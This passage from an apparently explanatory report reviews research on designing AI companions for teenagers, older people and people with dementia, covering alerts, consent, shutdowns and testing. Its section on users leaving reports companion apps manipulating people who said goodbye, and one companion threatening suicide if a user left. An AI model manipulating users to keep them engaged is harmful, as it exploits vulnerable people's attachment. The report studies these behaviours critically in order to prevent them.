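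*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, examined what happens when users know that their companion is artificial. It sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers, though nobody verified the writers' ages. Knowing that the companion was an AI did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. Reminding teenagers that they are talking to a machine may therefore correct a false belief without making the companion easier to leave.

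### The CARE framework

In the first study, Namvarpour and colleagues used the teenagers' accounts to propose a design framework called CARE. It has four principles:

- **Comprehensive needs:** Designers should expect teenagers to bring grief, flirtation and thoughts of self-harm to a product sold as entertainment. Teenagers and mental health experts should help to design and test it.
- **Attachment-awareness:** Designers shouldn't assume that a user has a loving home. A stock refusal can make an isolated teenager feel more alone.
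- **Respectful empathy:** The companion should offer support without pretending to be human. It might point out that the user kept working on a hard assignment, which gives them credit without claiming to be proud of them.
- **Ease of exit:** Conversations should have natural stopping points, and users should be able to save a story and return to it. The companion should also help those who want to cut down.

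Nobody has tested whether a companion built this way reduces overuse. The researchers' argument against firm restrictions, that strict filters frustrate teenagers and leave the underlying need unmet, is also weaker than it first appears. Seventeen posts described quitting because the app had become too censored, almost as many as described cutting back because of life offline, and only six described trying similar sites. One user who had spent more than ten hours a day on the app found that it "lost its spark" after new restrictions, which may have been a good outcome.

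Sudden restrictions are riskier because they can cut off a teenager who has nothing to replace the companion. Critics raised this concern when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s. A bedtime that the teenager helps to set would be gentler. The app could save the story at a stopping point and end ordinary chat for the night, while keeping crisis help available. Teenagers in the study described losing sleep, which is a good reason for such a limit.

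### Limits that experts agree on

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) combines the results of expert consultations, a two-day workshop with industry and child-safety groups, and an international meeting that included OpenAI, Google and young people. The workshop participants agreed on several limits for users under 18. An AI should not be sexual or romantic, even in role-play. It should not suggest that it alone understands the user, imply that it is sentient, agree with everything or discourage the user from leaving. It should be cautious when it knows little about a situation, and should direct a teenager who mentions self-harm to human support.

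Participants did not agree on how warm an AI should be. In one exercise, small groups wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend was jealous of their other friends. The practical advice was almost identical, but in the warmer reply the AI claimed to have gone through the same thing at that age and asked to hear what the friend said next. Participants judged this version riskier, although neither reply was tested with teenagers. Neugnot-Cerioli also cites a study in which adolescents with poorer relationships and more stress were especially drawn to chatbots that talked like a friend. The teenagers most attracted to a warm persona may therefore have the fewest alternatives.

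The evidence that design affects what students learn is firmer. In a field experiment that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, high school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. Those who used a version resembling ordinary ChatGPT did better during practice but worse once they lost access. A version that gave hints largely avoided this problem. Friendship differs from mathematics, but the result is a reason to have a companion help a teenager work out what to say to a friend before it offers a finished message.

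Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that expert agreement can't establish long-term effects, but it is still a reasonable basis for ruling out romance and exclusivity, because a teenager can get help with a quarrel or homework without either. Other settings should change with age. Under the children's rights principle of "evolving capacities", young people should gain more control as their judgement develops, so a 17-year-old should have more privacy than a 13-year-old. Younger children need separate research, and makers have little basis for giving an eight-year-old a companion to confide in alone.

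### Parental controls and unsafe homes

Parental controls let a parent limit or observe a child's use of a companion. A parent might set hours, block certain subjects, see how long the child spends chatting or read a summary of the conversations. A distress alert tells the parent only about signs of serious danger. OpenAI sent such alerts to parents before it launched Trusted Contact for adults.

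In the main study of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed excerpts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high-risk as soon as it mentioned suicide or flirtation, whereas experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. Parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. Experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis and otherwise rely on safeguards within the conversation.

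A companion that alerted parents to every mention of suicide would report a teenager writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. One that always waited for a pattern could miss a teenager who has never mentioned suicide before and plans to die tonight. A single clear statement of immediate danger should be enough for an alert, while an ambiguous remark should lead the companion to ask a direct question.

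Broad monitoring can also do harm. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps were one-star, and children reported that the apps had damaged their relationships with their parents. Angry children are probably more likely to write reviews, but a teenager who expects a parent to read every message has reason to stop confiding.

The conflict is most serious when the danger is at home. Suppose Leah, who is 15, tells her companion that she is attracted to girls and that her stepfather would throw her out if he knew. Parents in the interviews worried about companions promoting views on sexual identity that conflicted with their family's beliefs. A summary designed to address that worry could reveal Leah's secret to her stepfather. If she has written that he hits her, he could learn from an alert that she has begun to talk about it.

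During set-up, a maker could privately ask teenagers to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher. If Leah describes abuse, the system should keep any alert or summary from reaching her stepfather, help her contact a child-protection service and pass the case to a trained reviewer. His screen should look the same as before, because a notice that alerts had stopped would expose her.

A teenager might invent abuse to escape supervision, but the lie would achieve less than they hoped because the alert would still go to another adult. A harder problem is that a company can't investigate a family from a chat, and a mistaken report could bring social workers to an innocent family's home. The reviewer should respond to Leah's account by changing who receives an alert, and should leave any investigation to the authorities.

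For most teenagers, a parent is still the best person to alert. A parent can sit with them, lock away medication or drive them to hospital. The companion should tell the teenager from the start what a parent can see, and parents should usually be alerted to danger but not be able to read the conversations.

### Companion robots for older people

Older people with capacity can choose their own companion, but the devices aimed at them often do more than talk. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) describe a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics. ElliQ uses a camera and a microphone to decide when to start a conversation. It suggests games and video calls, gives health reminders and asks about wellbeing. The company has also developed a weekly report that owners can share with their doctors.

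A robot that starts conversations may help someone who would never open an app, but some ElliQ users were surprised or annoyed when the robot spoke first. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found such behaviour intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. Owners should be able to choose when and how often the robot starts a conversation.

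In a survey of users of the ElliQ robot, 173 of the 278 people approached responded. Of these, 80% reported feeling less lonely in the robot's company, 74% thought their lives had clearly improved since it arrived, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. Even if none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, about half of everyone approached did. But the loneliness question was about how people felt with the robot there, the survey had no comparison group, and respondents were more active users than non-respondents.

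The evidence comes largely from the manufacturer. Intuition Robotics employees helped write the paper, the company collected the data, and ElliQ itself presented the survey to users. Some of the care programmes paid for the service, while the older people neither paid nor received money. Broadbent and colleagues also cite a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, reported by New York's Office for the Aging. They do not explain whether 95% of people improved or average loneliness fell by 95%. They call for randomised trials.

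They also suggest that trust in ElliQ can be measured by how often, how consistently and how deeply someone talks to it. A dependent user would score high on all three, so a maker should not treat a high score as a sign of success.

South Korea's Hyodol is a doll that looks and behaves like a young grandchild. It asks about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep, responds to touch, and shares its monitoring data with guardians and local welfare centres through an app. Some owners knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations with 12 frequent users and found that the older users saw the doll as family. The paper also notes that the South Korean government subsidises public health institutions that adopt digital technology to care for older people.

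*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users for about six months. The users' average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. Average scores on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number of people at high risk fell from 92 to 51. Average loneliness scores fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and people became slightly better at taking their medicines.

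Everyone in the study had the doll, so the study can't show how many would have improved without it. Participants also received home care, and the programme included remote mental health sessions. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, and the difference in season could have affected people's mood. Among the 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. People who started more conversations with Hyodol improved more, but feeling better may have made them more talkative.

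Studies with a comparison group are more informative. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among the 30 who had a care robot. It also describes a Hyodol study in which apparent reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant.

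The monitoring has a serious problem with false alarms. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, tried to detect depression from Hyodol's records, including how often people did quizzes, chatted, ate and patted the doll. They trained a model on 170 users and tested it on 45 others, ten of whom had depression that required referral. The model flagged nine of the ten, but also 28 of the other 35. Only 24% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% if it had flagged everyone.

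The researchers, whose listed affiliations include the company Digital Medic, suggest that a flag should first lead to a short phone call from a welfare worker or a repeat questionnaire. That would be much safer than an automatic referral. But there are so many false alarms that the welfare centre could do almost as well by phoning everyone.

### Companionship and dependence in Guangzhou

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. After adjusting for demographic, household, health and digital circumstances, they found that users scored 1.175 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The difference was larger among people with weaker ties to family and friends. For each five-point increase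 on a scale of human connectedness, it shrank by 0.587 points:

Difference = −1.175 + 0.587 × (connectedness − average connectedness) ÷ 5

Users therefore scored about 1.76 points lower than non-users among people five points below average on connectedness, but only 0.59 points lower among people five points above average.

By contrast, each additional point on a scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness among the 168 users, even after adjusting for how often they used AI. Dependence here means reliance that comes with emotional disruption or reduced control.

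Both results can be true, since people who use AI for company may be less lonely on average while those who depend on it most are lonelier than other users. But this was a single survey, so it can't show what caused either pattern. Sociable people may be more willing to try a companion, and lonely people may become more dependent on one. The sample also wasn't random, so the 39% who used AI for companionship may not reflect older people in Guangzhou. A maker that wants to identify users who need help will learn more by asking how they feel when the companion is unavailable than by counting their conversations.

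### Objections to robot care

Some critics object to companion robots even when older people enjoy them. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that a robot can't care about anyone, so a person who feels cared for by it is mistaken. They thought it wrong to encourage this false belief, because being loved matters in a way that merely believing it does not. They also expected robots to reduce human contact. Even a robot that only mops floors can do this, because the cleaner it replaces may have been the only person who talked with the older person.

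In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey shared these concerns and added others, including loss of privacy, loss of liberty and feeling treated like an object. A camera that can detect a fall can also film someone undressing. A robot that stops its owner from using a dangerous cooker might come to control much more of her day. But the Sharkeys also thought robots could make older people more independent, and called for weighing these benefits against the risks.

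*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found both opportunities and hazards on most of these points. Robots can relieve exhausted carers, which may reduce neglect. Some people may also find a machine less intrusive than a human carer during private tasks. During a pandemic, the alternative to a robot may be no company at all. The pandemic argument is weaker in ordinary times, when a care provider can choose whether to pay for visits. A buyer should record how many human visits each person receives before and after the robot arrives, and treat a drop in visits as a failure unless the person asked for fewer.

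The usual reply to the charge of deception is that people can knowingly enjoy a pretence. A woman who knits a hat for Hyodol may know that it is not a child, just as a reader knows that a novel's characters are not real. This partly answers the objection, but the teenagers' accounts suggest that people can feel guilt or grief over something they know is artificial. The reply is weakest for people with dementia, who may lose track of the pretence. Leineweber and colleagues also note that childlike robots may infantilise the people who use them.

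Surveillance forces a choice between values most people want to keep, such as safety and privacy. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a framework by Tom Sorell and Heather Draper that puts an older person's autonomy above safety, privacy and other values. Older people and carers in focus groups largely agreed, except when safety was at risk. In another study, participants considered an older person who needed a bathroom camera to detect falls but wanted it to stop filming. Medical staff were more concerned about dignity and respecting the request, while caregivers thought observation was necessary. The designers responded with software that analyses the positions of a person's joints without storing the camera images.

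Such compromises are often better than choosing one value outright. A device can process images locally, show clearly when it is sensing and have a working mute button. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend controls like these and suggest counting false alarms per day, because staff may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

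Designers also have to decide whom the device should serve. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes research in which older people wanted an assistant to preserve their control for as long as possible and to share more information with others if their health declined. This is a sensible default, but someone has to decide when the decline is serious enough to share more, and the relative who wants the information shouldn't make that decision alone.

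### Consent and assent in dementia

A person with dementia may be unable to make one decision but still able to make others. Supported decision-making means helping a person to make her own choice before anyone makes it for her. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to provide access to such support.

Suppose Joan, who is 82 and has early dementia, is considering a companion that can detect falls. Her niece Karen could show her the device in the morning, when Joan thinks most clearly, and explain one function at a time, "It can hear you. If you fall, it rings me." Joan could try it for an afternoon and then describe in her own words what it does. The maker should let her have the conversation without the camera if she prefers. While she can still explain her reasons, she could also record what she would want later.

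If Joan can no longer understand a decision even with help, a proxy may have to consent for her. The proxy should start with what she has said and valued, and consider how she responds now. Relatives can have their own interests. A son might want constant monitoring so he can visit less, or be curious about what his mother says about him. The maker should therefore record what the proxy agreed to, set a date for reviewing it and keep conversations private unless there is a specific reason to share them.

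Joan's assent still matters after that. Assent is agreement that someone shows through words or behaviour when they can't give full consent. It has to be continuous, because an earlier agreement means little if Joan has forgotten it. If she tells the companion to be quiet, turns away or covers its camera with a tea towel, it should stop, and a carer can offer it again another day. If she keeps refusing, Karen should remove it and look for something less intrusive, such as a pressure mat that detects falls without a microphone.

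A talking companion also has to handle mistaken beliefs. If Joan asks when her late husband will be home, pretending to be him would exploit her confusion, while telling her every evening that he has died could make her grieve each time. The companion might instead say, "You're thinking about Tom. What did he like for his tea?" If she becomes distressed or tries to go out and look for him, it should call a carer.

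PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and voice, avoids some of these problems because it makes animal sounds and never claims to be anyone. In dementia care, it also tends to be used in a more structured way than a companion that is always on. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports on 85 people with dementia in six homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one or three sessions a week for a month. Residents used the robot in these sessions without direction from health professionals. In the homes with three sessions, a score for the burden on caregivers fell by 3.29 points. The severity of residents' symptoms fell by 1.98 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.10 to a rise of 0.15, so the trial did not establish that residents benefited.

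The researchers attribute the uncertain result to the trial's small size. With only six homes, differences in staff or routine could also have affected the findings, and every home had the robot, so there was no comparison group without it. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes earlier research in which residents with less severe cognitive impairment and agitation gained more from PARO. It also cites work suggesting that staff should adapt sessions to each person. For example, a carer might place the robotic seal on the table, wait to see whether a resident reaches for it, and take it away when she loses interest. None of this research shows that a talking companion would be safe or helpful for someone with dementia.

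### Starting settings for each group

The settings below are starting points that makers would still have to test. The settings in the last column should apply to an older person only for decisions that she can no longer make even with support, and she should return to her previous settings if she recovers.

| Setting | Teenagers | Older people with capacity | People with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
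| Consent | The teenager agrees and a parent gives permission, with more control for the teenager as they mature | The user decides, whoever pays | Supported decisions first, then a proxy if necessary, with continuing assent |
| Alerts | A parent hears about serious danger, unless home may be unsafe, in which case another adult or service does | The user chooses the contacts and what they hear | A named carer checks flags in person or by phone before making a referral, but falls and other emergencies get an immediate response |
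| Warmth | Friendly and honest about being an AI, with no romance, claimed feelings or exclusivity | Attentive, with no claimed needs, and the user chooses how often it speaks first | Calm and simple, without impersonating relatives or asking the user to look after it |
| Time limits | An agreed bedtime for ordinary chat, with crisis help always available | Voluntary limits that the user can override | Short sessions that end when the user tires or turns away |
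| Human contact | Practice for conversations with friends, and access to a trusted adult | Calls and visits that the user wants, with no cut in care because of the device | A carer who introduces the device and watches how the user responds, with no cut in personal care |

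## Planning for breaks, departures and shutdowns

Such settings protect people only while the companion is running. It may stop because the user wants to leave, the provider changes or withdraws it, or the user no longer needs protection. Each ending needs its own plan, and so do short breaks.

An outage is most dangerous when nobody notices it. Suppose a bedside device rings its owner's daughter if the owner isn't up by ten. If the device loses its connection overnight, it can't ring, and the daughter takes the silence to mean that all is well. The device should therefore send a regular signal to the provider's servers, which should alert the daughter if the signal stops. Martin needs a simpler safeguard, a copy of his crisis plan and the numbers he might ring, stored on his phone so that he can still reach them when the app is down.

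### When the user wants to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and a rate above 50% among some of the longest conversations. An app can use the goodbye as a chance to keep the user talking.

Researchers tested whether six popular apps use emotional manipulation when users say goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, such as "It's time for me to head out". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. The paper's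 headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and some described the companion physically holding the user back.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six randomly assigned replies. When the companion replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, though its message averages imply slightly more.

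The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to write back. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they were leaving.

The extra time was short, and the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so most had no pressing reason to leave. Guilt explained none of the effect, but people are unlikely to feel much obligation to a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. Martin might feel more after six months. Makers also have a commercial reason to avoid these tactics, because De Freitas and colleagues found in a final experiment that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research, adds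 that curiosity did less to keep people chatting when they sensed an intent to manipulate them.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had started romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. When one woman tried to break up with a jealous Character.AI character, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her scared to try another AI relationship. Another had decided to delete Replika after an exam but began to doubt her decision during the goodbye. When she logged in again several years later, for the study, it wrote that it had missed her. A third woman's companion would block her during arguments, and winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

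Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. A sample of sixteen volunteers can't show how common these patterns are. The company may not have planned the suicide threat, since a user had created the character and based it on a book character with a mental illness. But a maker can still block such replies, which would be especially dangerous from a companion that people turn to when they are suicidal.

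The one good reason for a protective companion to answer a goodbye with a question is that the user may be at risk of suicide. If Martin writes "Goodbye, and thanks for everything" after a bad evening, he may be going to bed or he may be planning to die. The companion should ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide. If he says no and nothing else suggests danger, it should let him go. Whether it asks should depend on what he has written, because asking every night would delay him for no reason.

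If Martin wants to leave for good, he should be able to delete the companion without discussing it with the companion first. A settings page can show him once what will stop, such as his sister's alerts. The provider should then tell his sister that the alerts have ended, without giving a reason, or she will keep relying on them. If he tries to delete the companion on a bad night, any delay he agreed to in his crisis directive should apply to ending the alerts.

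Martin may also come back. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports from the same interviews that people often returned to a companion after the relationship ended. If he does, the companion should greet him plainly and ask whether his old contacts and settings are still right.

### When the provider changes or withdraws the companion

Users can feel they have lost a companion even when it is still running. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*. The paper also cites research that found depression and traumatic responses among these users. When another app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, users organised digital funerals.

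People also became attached to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days, after they protested, and retired it in February 2026. One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and had concluded that a newer model would have the family's memories but would not be the same beings. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which users experienced a model's abrupt withdrawal as betrayal or as the death of someone irreplaceable.

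Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company gave about four weeks' notice and limited teenagers' daily chat time in the meantime, but several users still called the ban "absolute hell". Their distress doesn't show that the ban was wrong. It is also unclear how most teenagers coped, because the Reddit posts studied in *"Death" of a Chatbot* contained little discussion of measures aimed at minors.

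The researchers wanted to know why similar changes devastated some users and only annoyed others. They gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to be about losing a companion. They then analysed about 800 by hand, stopping when new posts no longer added anything to their categories.

Users who described the companion in human terms tended to express more intense grief. How users responded to the loss depended largely on whether they thought it was permanent. Those who thought they could reverse it often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a new system, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and felt addicted to the cycle. Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. So were users who had ended the relationship themselves, though this may only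 be because people leave when they are ready.

A provider should state plainly whether a change is permanent. In 2025, OpenAI restored a model it had withdrawn after users protested, which may have encouraged them to hope that protest would undo the next withdrawal too.

Character.AI's adult users now face uncertainty too. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the service was still running, that it would close if no suitable buyer came forward, and that they could export their data. In December, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company had agreed a sale to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)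 says the bid was worth over $32 million and the platform will continue, but a court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing on December 7 and 8.

The sale also raises the question of what happens to things people told the companion in confidence. Before the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company planned to sell conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, along with internal risk scores for users it had flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the terms did not meaningfully limit how a buyer could use or resell this information. The company has since announced that it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data. Adults' chats will go to the buyer so that those users can keep using their accounts.

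The risk scores matter most for a protective companion. A record that Martin was suicidal in March would exist only because he trusted the companion, and a new owner might want to use it for something other than his safety. Since a provider can't guarantee that its privacy promises will survive bankruptcy, it should delete such records as soon as they stop being useful for keeping him safe. It should also ask for his consent again before giving a new owner any that remain.

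### When the user no longer needs protecting

Sometimes a companion has done what it was for. Martin might go three months without a bad night and start ringing his sister when he feels low. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes four principles for designing an ending, which the researchers derived by matching the patterns in the Reddit posts to theories of grief and to self-determination theory:

- **Closure:** Endings should be clear, and users should be able to start them. This draws on the idea of ambiguous loss, where people struggle to grieve because someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone.
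- **Restoration:** The app should make room for sadness and then help the user turn to what comes next. In the theory behind this principle, people adapt to a loss by moving back and forth between grieving and rebuilding their lives.
- **Practice:** Role-play should prepare users for conversations with people.
- **Relatedness:** The app should direct users towards human relationships, so that they don't simply move to another companion.

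The researchers illustrated these principles with mock-up screens in which the companion is a cloud, which people already expect to form and drift away. When a user has contacted a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites them to consider ending the connection. On another screen, the companion itself suggests ending it. In a shared ritual, the user and companion then acknowledge that the companion mattered but wasn't real, and the user reviews what they have achieved with other people.

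Nobody has tested whether these screens help, and the researchers offer them as material for discussion. A user's contact with one friend would also be a poor reason for a protective companion to suggest an ending, because a man who has recently been suicidal may still need protection after one good phone call.

The maker would do better to revisit the harm it named when it gave the companion its role. If Martin's bad nights have stopped, the maker can ask him which functions he still wants. He might give up the nightly chats but keep the alert to his sister for another six months. He should also be able to restart the chats without proving that he is ill again. Someone who uses a companion to manage a permanent disability may never stop needing it.

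### A goodbye that doesn't deepen the bond

A designed goodbye could strengthen the attachment it is meant to end, because a ceremony presents the software as someone who is leaving. One woman doubted her decision to delete Replika during a farewell. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose most in the last week. In the Reddit study, grief was more intense among people who humanised their companions, which is a reason to be wary of a companion that proposes a parting.

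Ending without a goodbye also has problems, because users may not know whether the companion has gone for good. The company could announce the ending in its own name, outside the chat. The companion can then answer questions about it and offer a last conversation about the user's plans. For example, it might write, "This service closes on 30 June. Ringing your sister helped on your last three bad nights. Priya from the community team will call you on Tuesday." It shouldn't say that it is afraid, will miss the user or doesn't want to be switched off, even if the user asks it to. Otherwise the user may spend their last evening with the companion comforting it.

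A maker could test the effect of a last conversation by randomly assigning volunteers who are about to lose a companion to receive either a plain notice or the same notice and a last conversation. A month later, it would compare the two groups' distress, whom they now turn to, and how many have tried to recreate the companion elsewhere. If the last conversation leads more people to try to recreate the companion, the maker should drop the conversation.

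### Handing over the protective role

Isolated users may not open emails, so they need notice by letter or phone call as well as in the app. The notice should give the reason, the final date and what will replace each function. Anyone who receives alerts should get it too.

Tapering, or reducing use in steps before the end, lets the provider find out who is struggling while the companion can still help. None of the studies here tested it, and it won't suit everyone. One Reddit user who had decided to leave relied on strict rules against going back or sending "one last message". Providers should therefore let users choose between a taper and a clean break. Either way, the provider should reduce or stop only ordinary chat, and keep crisis help and alerts running until someone else has taken them over.

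*"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends phasing in changes, sometimes by running the old and new models side by side, and letting users export their records in an open, readable format. Exporting has a risk, because the user who kept reviving a lost companion used saved conversations to do it. A provider could offer two files. The first would be a page or two that Martin could give to a nurse, listing his warning signs, what has helped and whom to call. The second would be his full conversation history, as an optional download.

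A protective companion also needs a named person or service to take over from it. The helplines that went unused in Ajmani and colleagues' survey suggest that a list of phone numbers isn't enough. Whoever takes over should speak to the user at least once while the companion is still running, and the companion can help the user prepare for that conversation.

If a user is in crisis on the closing date, cutting them off could remove the only support they are using. The provider should keep crisis help, but not ordinary chat, running for them until a person has taken over. If the companion itself has become dangerous, for instance by encouraging suicide, the provider should instead switch it off at once and have a person contact its most vulnerable users the same day.

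### A shutdown plan for 10,000 users

Suppose a company has to close a companion that serves 10,000 isolated people. All the numbers in this plan are invented for illustration.

Staff first ask each user what they rely on the companion for and who else could help. They find that 7,000 mainly want company and have at least one person to turn to. Another 2,500 have nobody or don't reply, and 500 have recently been suicidal or depend on the companion to detect emergencies. Staff assume that people who don't reply need a call, because they may be ill.

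| Weeks | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Stops accepting new users, announces the final date and asks users what they need |
| 3–4 | Offers both export files and finds services or volunteers for the 3,000 people with greater needs |
| 5–8 | Introduces users to their new helpers and runs replacement alarms alongside the companion |
| 9–12 | Tapers ordinary chat for those who want it and ends it for everyone after week 12 |
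| 13–16 | Keeps crisis help and alerts running for anyone without a handover, continues weekly calls, then deletes remaining records |

The staff time would be:

- 7,000 users, of whom one in ten needs 15 minutes of help: 175 hours
- 2,500 users with two half-hour calls each: 2,500 hours
- 500 users with a half-hour call every week from week 5 to week 16: 3,000 hours

That makes 5,675 hours. Missed calls, notes and arranging services might add half as much again, for a total of about 8,500. One person working on this 30 hours a week provides 480 hours over 16 weeks, so the company needs 18 people. At £30 an hour, the work costs about £255,000, or £25.50 per user.

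A company may not have £255,000 when it closes. It could set aside £1 per user per month from launch, which would cover the cost in just over two years, and put the money in a trust that its creditors can't reach.

The company should also commit to postponing the closing date unless at least 475 of the 500 people at highest risk have spoken to their new helper twice by the end of week 12. If that condition is met, staff would then concentrate on anyone remaining, visiting them if necessary.

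Sometimes a court order or a lack of money leaves a company only three days before it must shut down. Eighteen people could still call all 500 users in that time, at about nine calls each per day, but only if they already knew whom to call. The company would therefore need to keep an up-to-date list from the start, with users' consent. That list would be as sensitive as Character.AI's risk scores, so it should contain only a name, a phone number and a chosen contact for each user, and the trust that holds the money should also hold the list.

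## Testing the design and meeting legal duties

A company may have to close a companion, or withdraw a feature, that is harming the people it should protect. The company will notice the harm in time only if it measures whether the companion protects its users. Most apps track how long people use them and how satisfied they are, which doesn't measure protection.

### Why time spent and satisfaction mislead

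Time spent with a companion is an ambiguous measure of dependence. Two people might each spend 50 minutes a night with one. The first rehearses a call to her sister and makes it on Sunday. The second says good night four times but keeps getting drawn back in. A fall in use is also ambiguous, because the user may have recovered or may have stopped confiding after a mistaken alert.

Satisfaction surveys reach people still using the app, so they miss anyone who left feeling worse. People can also like something that harms them. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

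### Testing before release

A developer can test a companion over many simulated days by having a language model play the user. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* describes a project of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University, where a team is varying the characteristics of simulated users to learn which chatbot behaviours might contribute to unhealthy attachment (Lindahl, 2026). The team is also reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because researchers rarely see private conversations.

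A maker could test the companion by simulating 30 evenings of conversation with a character like Martin. On the fourth, he mentions the caller who is asking about his savings. On the twelfth, he says he is cutting down and logs off early. On the twentieth, he says his sister has invited him for the weekend but he would rather stay in. On the last, he writes, "Goodbye, and thanks for everything." Reviewers check whether the companion warned him about the caller, let him log off, took an interest in the visit and asked about suicide. The companion's replies will vary between runs, so the maker should repeat the test a few hundred times. The maker should also test a character who is grieving but in no danger, to check whether the companion treats all sadness as a crisis.

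Simpler scripts have already revealed large differences between products. Nepal and colleagues used scripts in which a simulated user refused help, and De Freitas and colleagues used ones in which the user said goodbye. These tests show how a companion behaves, but only studies with real users can show whether that behaviour leads someone like Martin to lose sleep or stop ringing his sister.

Makers can test a companion more cheaply with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring scheme. In *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite used 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours. They classified replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral, and found that all four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Single prompts can't show whether a companion that starts well becomes possessive after a month.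 A maker could also raise its score by making the companion colder, so it should also check warmth and helpfulness.

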